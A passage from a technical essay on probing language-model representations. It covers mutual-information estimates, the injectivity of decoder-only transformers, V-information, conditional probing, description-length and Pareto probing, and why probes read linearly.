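| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
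| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. BERT's gains on these labels were positive in every language but modest, with a maximum of 12% of the label's entropy, in English. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that the word alone usually determines its part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of what a network encodes about context.

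If BERT's hidden state identifies the word, the true gain cannot be negative, because the fastText vector can be looked up from the word and, by the data processing inequality, cannot carry more information about the label than the hidden state does. The negative values are estimates, which equal the true gain plus the fastText probe's penalty minus the BERT probe's penalty. In Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.23 bits on fastText. The true conditional entropy given BERT is therefore at most 0.23 bits, so the best of 50 tuned probes on BERT had a penalty of at least 0.13 bits. A shortage of labels may explain some of this, but the Finnish estimate was also negative, with more than 160,000 labelled words.

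A second baseline applies the integer code to words, using a one-hot code that identifies each word and contains nothing else. In principle this code carries at least as much information as the fastText vector, which is a function of the word. Yet in Tamil the probe's cross-entropy was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with the one-hot code, presumably because a probe that gets only an arbitrary code can learn nothing about words missing from its 6,329 training examples. The probe could not do for itself the computation that produced the fastText vectors. That computation improves the probe's score but does not increase the mutual information.

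Zhu and Rudzicz argued that these baselines and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are nearly equivalent. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and described the agreement as high, but the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. They compared these with the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy, which were just as weak (0.06 to 0.18). Their derivation also treats the control labels as independent of the hidden state, although the word determines its control label and the hidden state usually reveals the word. The two criteria may be related, but this is weak evidence for it.

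### Transformers keep their whole input

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the uniqueness assumption for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. These models read text from left to right, so the hidden state at the last token depends on the whole prompt. If the starting weights are random and prompt length is limited, then with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final hidden state at their last token, either before training or after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

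The proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and measures the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. A real-analytic function that equals zero throughout some region equals zero everywhere. So either $D$ is zero for all weights, or the weights that make it zero form a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

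To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the rest of the network so that the final state records only the last token. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head (a component that copies information between positions) to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and carry its token forward. The bad weights therefore have no volume, and random weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. The same holds for all pairs of prompts together, because there are finitely many prompts below the length limit.

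After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights are in the bad set is still zero. Each step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size, which must lie between 0 and 1. This map is also real-analytic, and the factor by which it scales small volumes is zero only on a set with no volume. A step therefore cannot move a region of weights that has volume into the bad set, which has none.

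Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models. They ran 100,000 prompts through several, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs of last-token states. No pair was closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also took the 10 prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

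The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store activations in a fixed number of bits, a limit that these tests cannot remove. A hidden state with 4,096 activations of 32 bits each can take at most $2^{131{,}072}$ values. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond about 7,700 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. Such collisions may be so rare that no search would ever find one.

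The proof also requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU or tanh. Its power series argument doesn't apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero and outputs zero for all negative inputs. Nor does the proof cover quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models rounded to 4 or 8 bits. The theorem covers gradient descent and its mini-batch versions, but most large language models are trained with adaptive methods such as Adam.

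The point about untrained networks is the most damaging for probing. The activations of a decoder-only transformer with random weights have as much mutual information with the grammar of the prompt, or with the Othello board that a list of moves leads to, as those of the best-trained model.

### The argument against nonlinear probes

These results support a common argument that a nonlinear probe's success says nothing about what a network has computed. Its premises are:

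1. A transformer's hidden states determine the text it has read, before training as well as after.
2. The hidden states therefore have the same mutual information with any variable as the text has.
3. A nonlinear probe measures mutual information.
4. A measurement that would give the same result on an untrained network, or on the raw text, is no evidence that the network computed the variable.

**Hidden states determine the text.** Apart from the limits above, this premise is well supported for decoder-only transformers, but only for the text so far. After processing "love" in "love is blind", such a model has no information about the later words, so its hidden state can carry no more information than the word itself about whether "love" is a noun here. The premise does not hold for all networks. After computing the sum, the adding network can discard the digits and keep only the sum, and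 no probe could then recover which digits it was given. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision and music transformers as an open problem.

The mutual information is the same for any variable, by the data processing inequality applied forwards and backwards as in Theorem 1. As Nikolaou and colleagues point out, a probe on such a model therefore never fails because information is missing.

For real probes, the argument fails at the premise that a nonlinear probe measures mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs, but may need a very large number of hidden units to do so. The probe must also find the right function from a limited set of labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang's own version of the claim requires the probe to be "sufficiently expressive" and to have "enough training data". A probe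 with 1,000 hidden units and 40,000 sentences may be far from meeting these conditions, and the negative gains in six languages show that even carefully tuned probes can fall measurably short.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, shows how much less a trained reader can recover than mutual information would allow. Badger froze language models and trained a second network, usually of the same size, to reconstruct a 512-token passage from the final hidden state of its last token. An unlimited reader would recover everything. The second network recovered about 5% of the tokens when the frozen model had learned to predict the next word, and 4.7% when it was untrained. Much larger frozen models did little better, at 5.3% for a Llama model and 5.6% for a Qwen model, and even with 16-token passages the figure was only about 35%. The second network was capable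 of the task in principle, because it recovered 77% when Badger had trained a model of one architecture to preserve its input. Badger describes ordinary embeddings as containing little information about the input. That is wrong for the decoder-only models in terms of mutual information, but it fairly describes what a large trained reader could recover from them.

A reader with much more access to the model can recover the prompt exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the model's weights and its hidden states at every position. It tries a candidate token, runs the model, compares the resulting hidden state with the recorded one, and moves to the next position when they match. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average.

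Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. When they doubled the number of search steps and widened the shortlist of candidate tokens from 2,000 to 10,000, they recovered 97.5%. The hidden states contained complete information about the prompts in both cases, and only the amount of search changed. An ordinary probe does no search and has no copy of the network to run.

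A result is no evidence if it would have been the same anyway, but researchers can check whether it would have been. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights. On parts of speech, their probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on the random version and 97.3% on the trained one, so its success is almost no evidence of what training achieved. On dependency edges, the same probe scored 86.5% on the random version and 92.5% on the trained one. The bilinear probe scored 79.9% and 89.7%, so strengthening the probe narrowed the gap without closing it. ELMo is not a transformer, and the theorem does not guarantee that either version keeps the whole sentence. But researchers have found the same kind of gap in transformers, where nonlinear probes do much worse on an untrained Othello-GPT than on a trained one.

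The argument is therefore valid only in the limit of unlimited probes and unlimited data. If a real nonlinear probe does clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that is evidence that training made the variable easier to compute from the hidden state. The advantage does not establish how much of the computation the probe did itself. For example, training might only make two other variables easier to read, and the probe could then combine them itself and still beat the same probe on an untrained network.

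## Usable information and the cost of extraction

A probe's cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy because the probe fits imperfectly. Researchers estimating mutual information have to treat this excess as error and reduce it with better probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead fixed the set of functions that a reader may use and asked how well the best of them predicts. Any excess that remains with the best function is then part of the result, because it reflects how poorly the format of the information suits that reader.

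### Predictive families and V-information

Xu and colleagues call the set of permitted functions a predictive family, $\mathcal{V}$. Each function $f$ in it receives either an observation $x$ or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability $f[x](y)$ for every possible value $y$ of the target $Y$. The family must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that for any distribution one of its functions can output, it must contain a function that outputs that distribution whatever the input. Linear softmax probes qualify, because a probe with all its weights set to zero outputs a distribution that depends only on its bias terms. Hewitt and colleagues point out that probes with a frozen random first layer would not qualify if they received two inputs, because the frozen layer mixes the inputs and the probe cannot ignore one while using the other.

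The V-entropy of $Y$ is the lowest average surprise that the family can achieve, with or without the observation:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big] \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

Here inf means the lowest value that the functions reach or approach. V-information is the difference that the observation makes:

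$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

A linear probe can match the overall frequencies of the labels with its constants alone, so for linear probes $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = H(Y)$. The identity behind the variational bound then gives

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = I(X;Y) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{KL}_f$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_f$ is the penalty for using $f$. Linear V-information is therefore the mutual information minus the smallest penalty that any linear probe pays. It is never negative, because the family always includes functions that disregard the observation.

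If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, one of them predicts the true distribution of $Y$ given each observation, and V-information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressors with Gaussian predictions of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose each $f$ predicts a normal distribution with variance ½ and mean $\phi(x)$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The negative natural logarithm of its density at $y$ is $(y - \phi(x))^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln \pi$. With the observation, the V-entropy is the smallest mean squared error plus $\frac{1}{2}\ln \pi$. Without it, the V-entropy is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \frac{1}{2}\ln \pi$. V-information is the difference, $R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

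In the adding network, the sum of the two digits has a variance of 16.5. A linear regression on both digits has an $R^2$ of 1. A regression on only the first digit has a mean squared error of 8.25, so its $R^2$ is 0.5. A regression on the hidden state that holds the signed sum $sc$ and the ink colour $c$ has an $R^2$ of 0, although those two activations determine the sum exactly.

### How processing creates usable information

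The data processing inequality applies to an unlimited reader, who can compute any $t(X)$ from $X$. A reader limited to $\mathcal{V}$ may be unable to compute $t$. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone may know the key that encrypts messages, but decrypting them takes a second, secret key. An unlimited reader could find the secret key, so decryption does not change the mutual information between the text and the message's topic. But if $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, the V-information about the topic is close to zero before decryption and much higher afterwards.

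Processing with $t$ cannot raise the V-information if applying $t$ and then any function in $\mathcal{V}$ gives another function in $\mathcal{V}$, because the reader could have done that processing itself. For example, a layer without a nonlinear function never increases linear V-information, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. This fits Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network, where most of the linear probe's improvement came from the first ReLU. Processing can also destroy usable information. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which applies V-information to how audio-language models handle tone of voice, notes that scrambling a hidden state one-to-one preserves its mutual information with a label but destroys the V-information.

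V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, unlike mutual information, which is symmetric. Cryptographers assume that some functions are quick to compute but impractical to reverse. If $h$ is such a function and $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything computable in polynomial time, $X$ has far more V-information about $h(X)$ than $h(X)$ has about $X$.

### Exclusive or, before and after one layer

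Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits, and let the target be $Y = a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. $Y$ has an entropy of 1 bit, and $a$ and $b$ together determine it, so the mutual information between the pair $(a, b)$ and $Y$ is 1 bit.

No linear probe gets all four cases right, as the first section showed, and linear V-information here is in fact exactly 0. A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and gives "yes" the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Writing $g(t) = \log_2(1 + e^t)$, its loss is $g(-s)$ when the answer is "yes" and $g(s)$ when the answer is "no". Over the four equally likely cases, the average loss is

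$$L = \tfrac14\big[g(-s_{10}) + g(-s_{01}) + g(s_{00}) + g(s_{11})\big]$$

Because $g$ curves upwards, the average of $g$ over four numbers is at least $g$ of their average. The four numbers here average 0, because $s_{10} + s_{01} = s_{00} + s_{11}$ for any weights. So $L \ge g(0) = 1$ bit. $L$ equals 1 bit when all the probe's weights are zero, so the probe does best by ignoring the input.

A linear probe can still reach 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, because the score $a + b - \tfrac12$ has the right sign in three of the four cases. But the probe is confidently wrong about $(1,1)$, which raises its average loss to 1.13 bits, worse than the 1 bit from always answering 50%. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prove that accuracy constrains an information estimate only loosely. With two labels, every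 wrong answer has a loss of at least 1 bit, so 75% accuracy on a balanced task limits the estimate to at most 0.75 bits. The lower limit depends on the smallest probability the probe gives to the correct label.

Now pass the two bits through a layer that computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, which is just $a+b$, and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$:

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $a$ XOR $b$ |
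|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target equals $h_1 - 2h_2$. A linear probe with the score $k(h_1 - 2h_2 - \tfrac12)$ has a loss of $\log_2(1 + e^{-k/2})$, which is about 0.01 bits at $k = 10$ and approaches 0 as $k$ grows. Linear V-information about the target has therefore risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. Entropy has fallen from 2 bits in the input to 1.5 in the hidden state, because the layer gives the same output for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Linear V-information about $a$ alone has fallen from 1 bit to 0.5.

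Suppose instead that the reader may also use the product $ab$. Because $a$ XOR $b$ equals $a + b - 2ab$, this reader gets the full bit from the raw input. The same layer therefore creates one bit of usable information about XOR for the linear reader and none for the reader with the product.

### Estimating V-information from samples

Estimators of mutual information do badly on vectors with many dimensions. The CPC estimator, for example, cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, so with batches of 64 examples it never gives more than 6 bits. Another, NWJ, has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true value. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for V-information that holds for any family of limited complexity. If the log-probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$, then with $N$ examples and with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ satisfies

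$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family's log-probabilities can correlate with random plus and minus signs on $N$ examples. It is higher for larger families and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Xu and colleagues calculate an explicit error bound for estimating V-information with linear regressors whose weights are bounded. If the observations and targets are vectors of length at most 1, the error with 40,000 examples is below about 0.16 natural-logarithm units with 90% confidence. This guarantee is weak because V-information cannot exceed 0.5 in that setting. But the bound does not depend on the number of activations in the hidden state, and using four times as many examples halves it.

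The guarantee also assumes that the researcher finds the function that fits the sample best. Training can come arbitrarily close to the best linear probe, because every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that when the family of functions is as large as a language model's, they assume training has found the best one.

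### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues used V-information to improve comparisons between layers. Researchers usually score one probe on a baseline, such as the fixed word vectors at the network's input, score another on a deeper layer, and subtract. The difference understates what the layer adds if the baseline and the layer hold different parts of the answer. Suppose a label consists of two independent fair bits, and the baseline holds only the first while the layer holds only the second. Each supplies 1 bit, so subtraction gives 0. Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline joined to the layer's hidden state, then subtracts the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's. The result estimates the conditional V-information, the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline. In the two-bit example, the first probe is left with 1 bit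 of uncertainty and the second with none, so the layer adds 1 bit.

With linear probes on ELMo's two contextual layers, and its word vectors as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues obtained these values in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
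| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that layer 2 scores lower on grammar partly because a probe has more trouble identifying the word there. The conditional figures support this for parts of speech, where the gap between the layers halves. For dependency labels the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so layer 1 does hold more usable information about grammar. The true conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. But the measured value for sentiment at layer 1 drops from 0.18 to 0.17, so differences of 0.01 in this table mean little.

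The effect is clearer in RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 12 contextual layers. Measured by subtraction, usable information about the 17 tags falls from 0.22 bits at layer 4 to 0.18 at layer 12. Measured by conditional probing, it falls only from 0.23 to 0.22, so the later layers mostly lose information that the word vectors already provided. Linearly usable information about sentiment does fall even after conditioning, from 0.19 bits at layer 7 to 0.08 at layer 12. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the method by choosing a floor that suits the scientific question instead of using another layer. It also adds a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts the target.

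Hewitt and colleagues use this kind of measurement to answer Pimentel's theorem. A network does useful work when it makes a property easier for a specified family of models to predict. V-information, unlike mutual information, can increase when this happens.

### Charging for the probe

V-information disregards how many examples a probe needs to find the right function. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) also accounted for this number, building on the minimum description length principle. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it as the idea that the shortest description of data provides the best explanation of it.

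Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a trained probe, the number of bits she needs is the sum of $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the labels, which is the probe's cross-entropy times the number of labels. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it. Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways.

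In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, at a cost of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution that training produces. Weights whose exact values matter little take few bits to send.

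In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and she and Bob train identical probes on them. Alice uses hers to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. Because Bob trains his own probe, Alice never sends any weights. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples, which it could not do if its inputs were arbitrary sentence numbers.

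Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell gives the real part-of-speech task first and the control task, with its random word labels, second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousand bits) | Online code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
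| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the control task, whose labels are nonsense, than on grammar, but the code for the control task was more than 1.6 times as long. The variational method also prunes units that a probe does not need. At layer 1 it cut the inputs to the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for grammar, and to 272 and 260 for the control task. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was shorter for grammar in all ten. Changing the random seed changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

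Description length separates trained from untrained networks less cleanly. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but gave every layer above them random weights. On parts of speech, the variational code was 483 thousand bits at the word vectors, 273 thousand at the random first layer and 209 thousand at the trained first layer. The random layer achieved about three-quarters of the trained layer's saving, or about three-fifths by the online code. Even a random contextual layer brings in information about neighbouring words, which the word vectors lack, so some of this saving is a gain in mutual information as well as in format. On one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits), although the online code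 was shorter for the trained network.

For a fixed probe family, the bits needed to describe the probe are spread over more labels as the dataset grows. If training finds the best function, the description length per label approaches the V-entropy. The two measures therefore differ most when labels are scarce or the function is hard to learn. They can agree, as they do for parts of speech in ELMo, where both rank layer 1 above layer 2. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers could combine conditional probing with description length, and that description length still requires choosing a probe family.

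### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) reject any single score. They argue that a researcher who considers only accuracy learns about the sentence and nothing about the representation, as Pimentel's earlier theorem implies. Considering only simplicity gives an equally odd result, because a bare code for each word's identity scores better than BERT. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, but that is often enough to predict its part of speech. A dictionary look-up that used only the training labels was right for 72–87% of words across five languages.

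They therefore train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier. The area under this frontier, called the hypervolume, summarizes it in one number, but they recommend always showing the curve as well.

The complexity of a linear probe can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For a probe with hidden layers, complexity can be measured by shuffling the labels of individual words and recording how well the probe memorises them. Unlike a control task, this test scores the probe on its training examples, and the same word can have different labels in different places.

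When complexity is measured by nuclear norm, the word-identity code and the fastText vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This comparison probably favors the word-identity code, because it was the only representation whose vectors Pimentel and colleagues trained along with the probe, and the norm measured only the probe's weight matrix. They blamed the tasks, which they called "toyish", and turned to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. BERT's hypervolume was then 0.57 in English against 0.40 for fastText, and 0.51 against 0.38 in Finnish. In Marathi, the smallest of these datasets in Pimentel's earlier experiments, fastText was still slightly ahead, at 0.27 against 0.25.

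They object to description length because the variational code depends on the distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and a researcher can choose $\alpha$ to favour particular probes. The online code needs no such distribution, but its length depends on the probe's architecture and training algorithm. Pareto curves show more of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity than either code does, but they still depend on how the researcher measures complexity. If two representations' curves cross, ranking them requires deciding how much complexity is acceptable.

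### Why linear scores peak in the middle layers

Linear probes often do best on a network's middle layers, even though the data processing inequality implies that mutual information with the label cannot increase with depth. Choi and colleagues explain this with the same decomposition that turns mutual information into V-information. The linear estimate at layer $i$ is the true mutual information minus the linear probe's penalty, so the estimate rises as long as the penalty falls faster than the mutual information does. The estimate declines again when later layers lose information about the label or encode it in a way that is harder for a linear probe to read.

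One study trained classifiers on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers, to identify which of 76 words a short recording contained. It compared a linear probe, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and a fine-tuned classifier made by retraining all the remaining layers of the network. The fine-tuned classifier recovered the most information and the linear probe the least. The linear probe did best on the middle layers, but the fine-tuned classifier still found the information in later ones, so much of the information the linear probe missed there had changed format rather than being lost. The evidence is weaker for the last few layers, because the fine-tuned classifier has fewer layers left to retrain, until it is itself a linear probe.

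The peak also depends on the task. It disappeared when the task was to identify individual speech sounds instead of words, and it faded as Choi and colleagues removed the rarer words, which made the task easier. In a decoder-only transformer, whose final hidden state almost certainly determines the whole prompt, the true mutual information at the last token is the same at every layer. Any rise or fall in a linear probe's curve there must come from the penalty and sampling error.

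Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a representation is. If a linear function separates two equally common classes with a gap of $d$ between their scores, the error in the linear estimate is less than $e^{-d}$. But multiplying the weights by ten multiplies $d$ by ten, just as raising $k$ did in the XOR example, so the gap describes the representation only if the size of the weights is limited.

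### Comparing two representations

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use V-information to decide whether two networks hold the same information. Researchers often test this by stitching, which feeds the first network's hidden states through a small trained map, the stitcher, into the remaining layers of the second. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the extra loss after stitching equals the conditional V-information that the second network's hidden state has about the task beyond the first's. Here V, the family of allowed predictors, consists of the second network's remaining layers with and without a permitted stitcher in front. They conclude that a fair comparison needs stitchers in both directions.

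With linear stitchers, the XOR layer shows why. Suppose the layers after $(h_1, h_2)$ compute $h_1 - 2h_2$. No linear map from $(a,b)$ gives them an input from which they can compute XOR, so the loss is at least 1 bit with stitching and almost 0 without it. In the other direction, suppose the remaining layers compute XOR from two raw bits. A linear map can give them $h_1 - 2h_2$ as the first bit and 0 as the second, and their output is correct. With stitchers of unlimited power, the first direction also works, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher. Almudévar and Ortega conclude more generally that representations that look different to a restricted reader may be identical to a more capable one.

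### Which family to choose

The theory specifies how to measure usable information for a given family $\mathcal{V}$, but gives little guidance on choosing one. A family that contains only constant functions yields 0 bits from any hidden state. If the hidden state determines the variable, a family that includes the function computing it yields the maximum. Both families satisfy the definition, as long as the second also includes the constant functions that optional ignorance requires.

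Sometimes the text's actual audience determines which reader to use. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy, with language models as the reader. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings' text held 0.143 bits more usable information about whether an AI shopping agent would select the product, while a human study found little or no change in what people could use. The same text therefore has two V-information values, one for AI agents and one for people.

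Even with a well-chosen family of functions, V-information does not measure what a particular system does with its signal. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose signals each carry one bit of V-information about a yes-or-no question. One always answers correctly and the other is wrong half the time. Their V-information is the same because it depends on the best function in the family, which the second system does not use.

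Hewitt and colleagues treat $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. They deliberately name no family as correct, and say that researchers should choose its form for reasons from outside the theory. The first part of the network to use a hidden state is the next layer, and what that layer can do in one step depends on the architecture.

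## Why the reader should be linear

The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. If some weighted sum equals a variable, a neuron with those weights computes that variable before applying any nonlinear function. Training a linear probe searches for such weights. The main argument for linear probes is therefore that they find information the next layer could use directly, which is a natural meaning of "explicit".

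### What a transformer reads in one step

A transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it received and passes on the total. A vector added at layer 3 is therefore still part of the total at layer 10, unless a layer in between cancels it. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer that works on each token separately.

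An attention head computes three vectors from the hidden states, called the query, the key and the value. For a token at position $t$ that attends to a token at position $s$, they are

$$q_t = W_Q h^t \qquad k_s = W_K h^s \qquad v_s = W_V h^s$$

The head takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into proportions with a softmax, and adds up the values from each position in those proportions. Every entry in the query, key and value vectors is a weighted sum of activations. A neuron in the MLP also computes a weighted sum of activations, then adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, so its activation is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. The scores for the next token at the end of the network are weighted sums of activations too.

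Suppose one weighted sum of the hidden state is high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. A key matrix containing those weights would let a later verb attend to plural subjects, and an MLP neuron with the same weights could switch on only for plurals. Each head and neuron can also read different variables from the same hidden state. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that the Othello board was linearly readable in Othello-GPT, suspected that networks often store knowledge linearly because "matrix multiplication can easily extract a different subset of linear features for each neuron" (quoted in Yuan and Søgaard, 2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*).

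Normalization complicates this slightly. Most transformers rescale the hidden state before each part reads it, typically by subtracting the mean of the activations and dividing by their standard deviation $r$. Subtracting the mean is linear. Dividing by $r$ turns a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ into $w \cdot h / r$, which has the same sign because $r$ is positive, so a yes-or-no probe without a constant gives the same answers before and after the division. With a constant $b$, the sign after the division depends on $w \cdot h + br$, so the threshold varies with $r$. To match the network exactly, a researcher can apply its normalization before training the probe.

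### Evidence from the visual system

Neuroscientists had made the same argument about brains. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, start from the fact that a neuron can compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold in a single step. Object recognition could be described as applying one very complicated function to the retina's signals, or as re-representing those signals in stages until a simple linear reader can identify the object. They call the difference "largely terminology", but prefer the second description because it matches how the visual system is built.

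DiCarlo and Cox (2007) picture each glimpse as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each of the retina's output cells. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces do not meet, but they are folded around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, so a linear reader, which can only draw a flat boundary, cannot separate them. In this account, the ventral stream, a series of brain areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), gradually flattens these surfaces and moves them apart.

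DiCarlo, Cox and their collaborators tested linear classifiers on the firing rates of about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. The classifiers accurately identified an object's category within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing, even when the object's position and size changed. Nonlinear classifiers were not much better, and the same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of the same size from primary visual cortex (V1). The classifiers were therefore not doing the recognition themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair to V1, because each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the image, so 200 of them cover less of an object than 200 IT neurons do.

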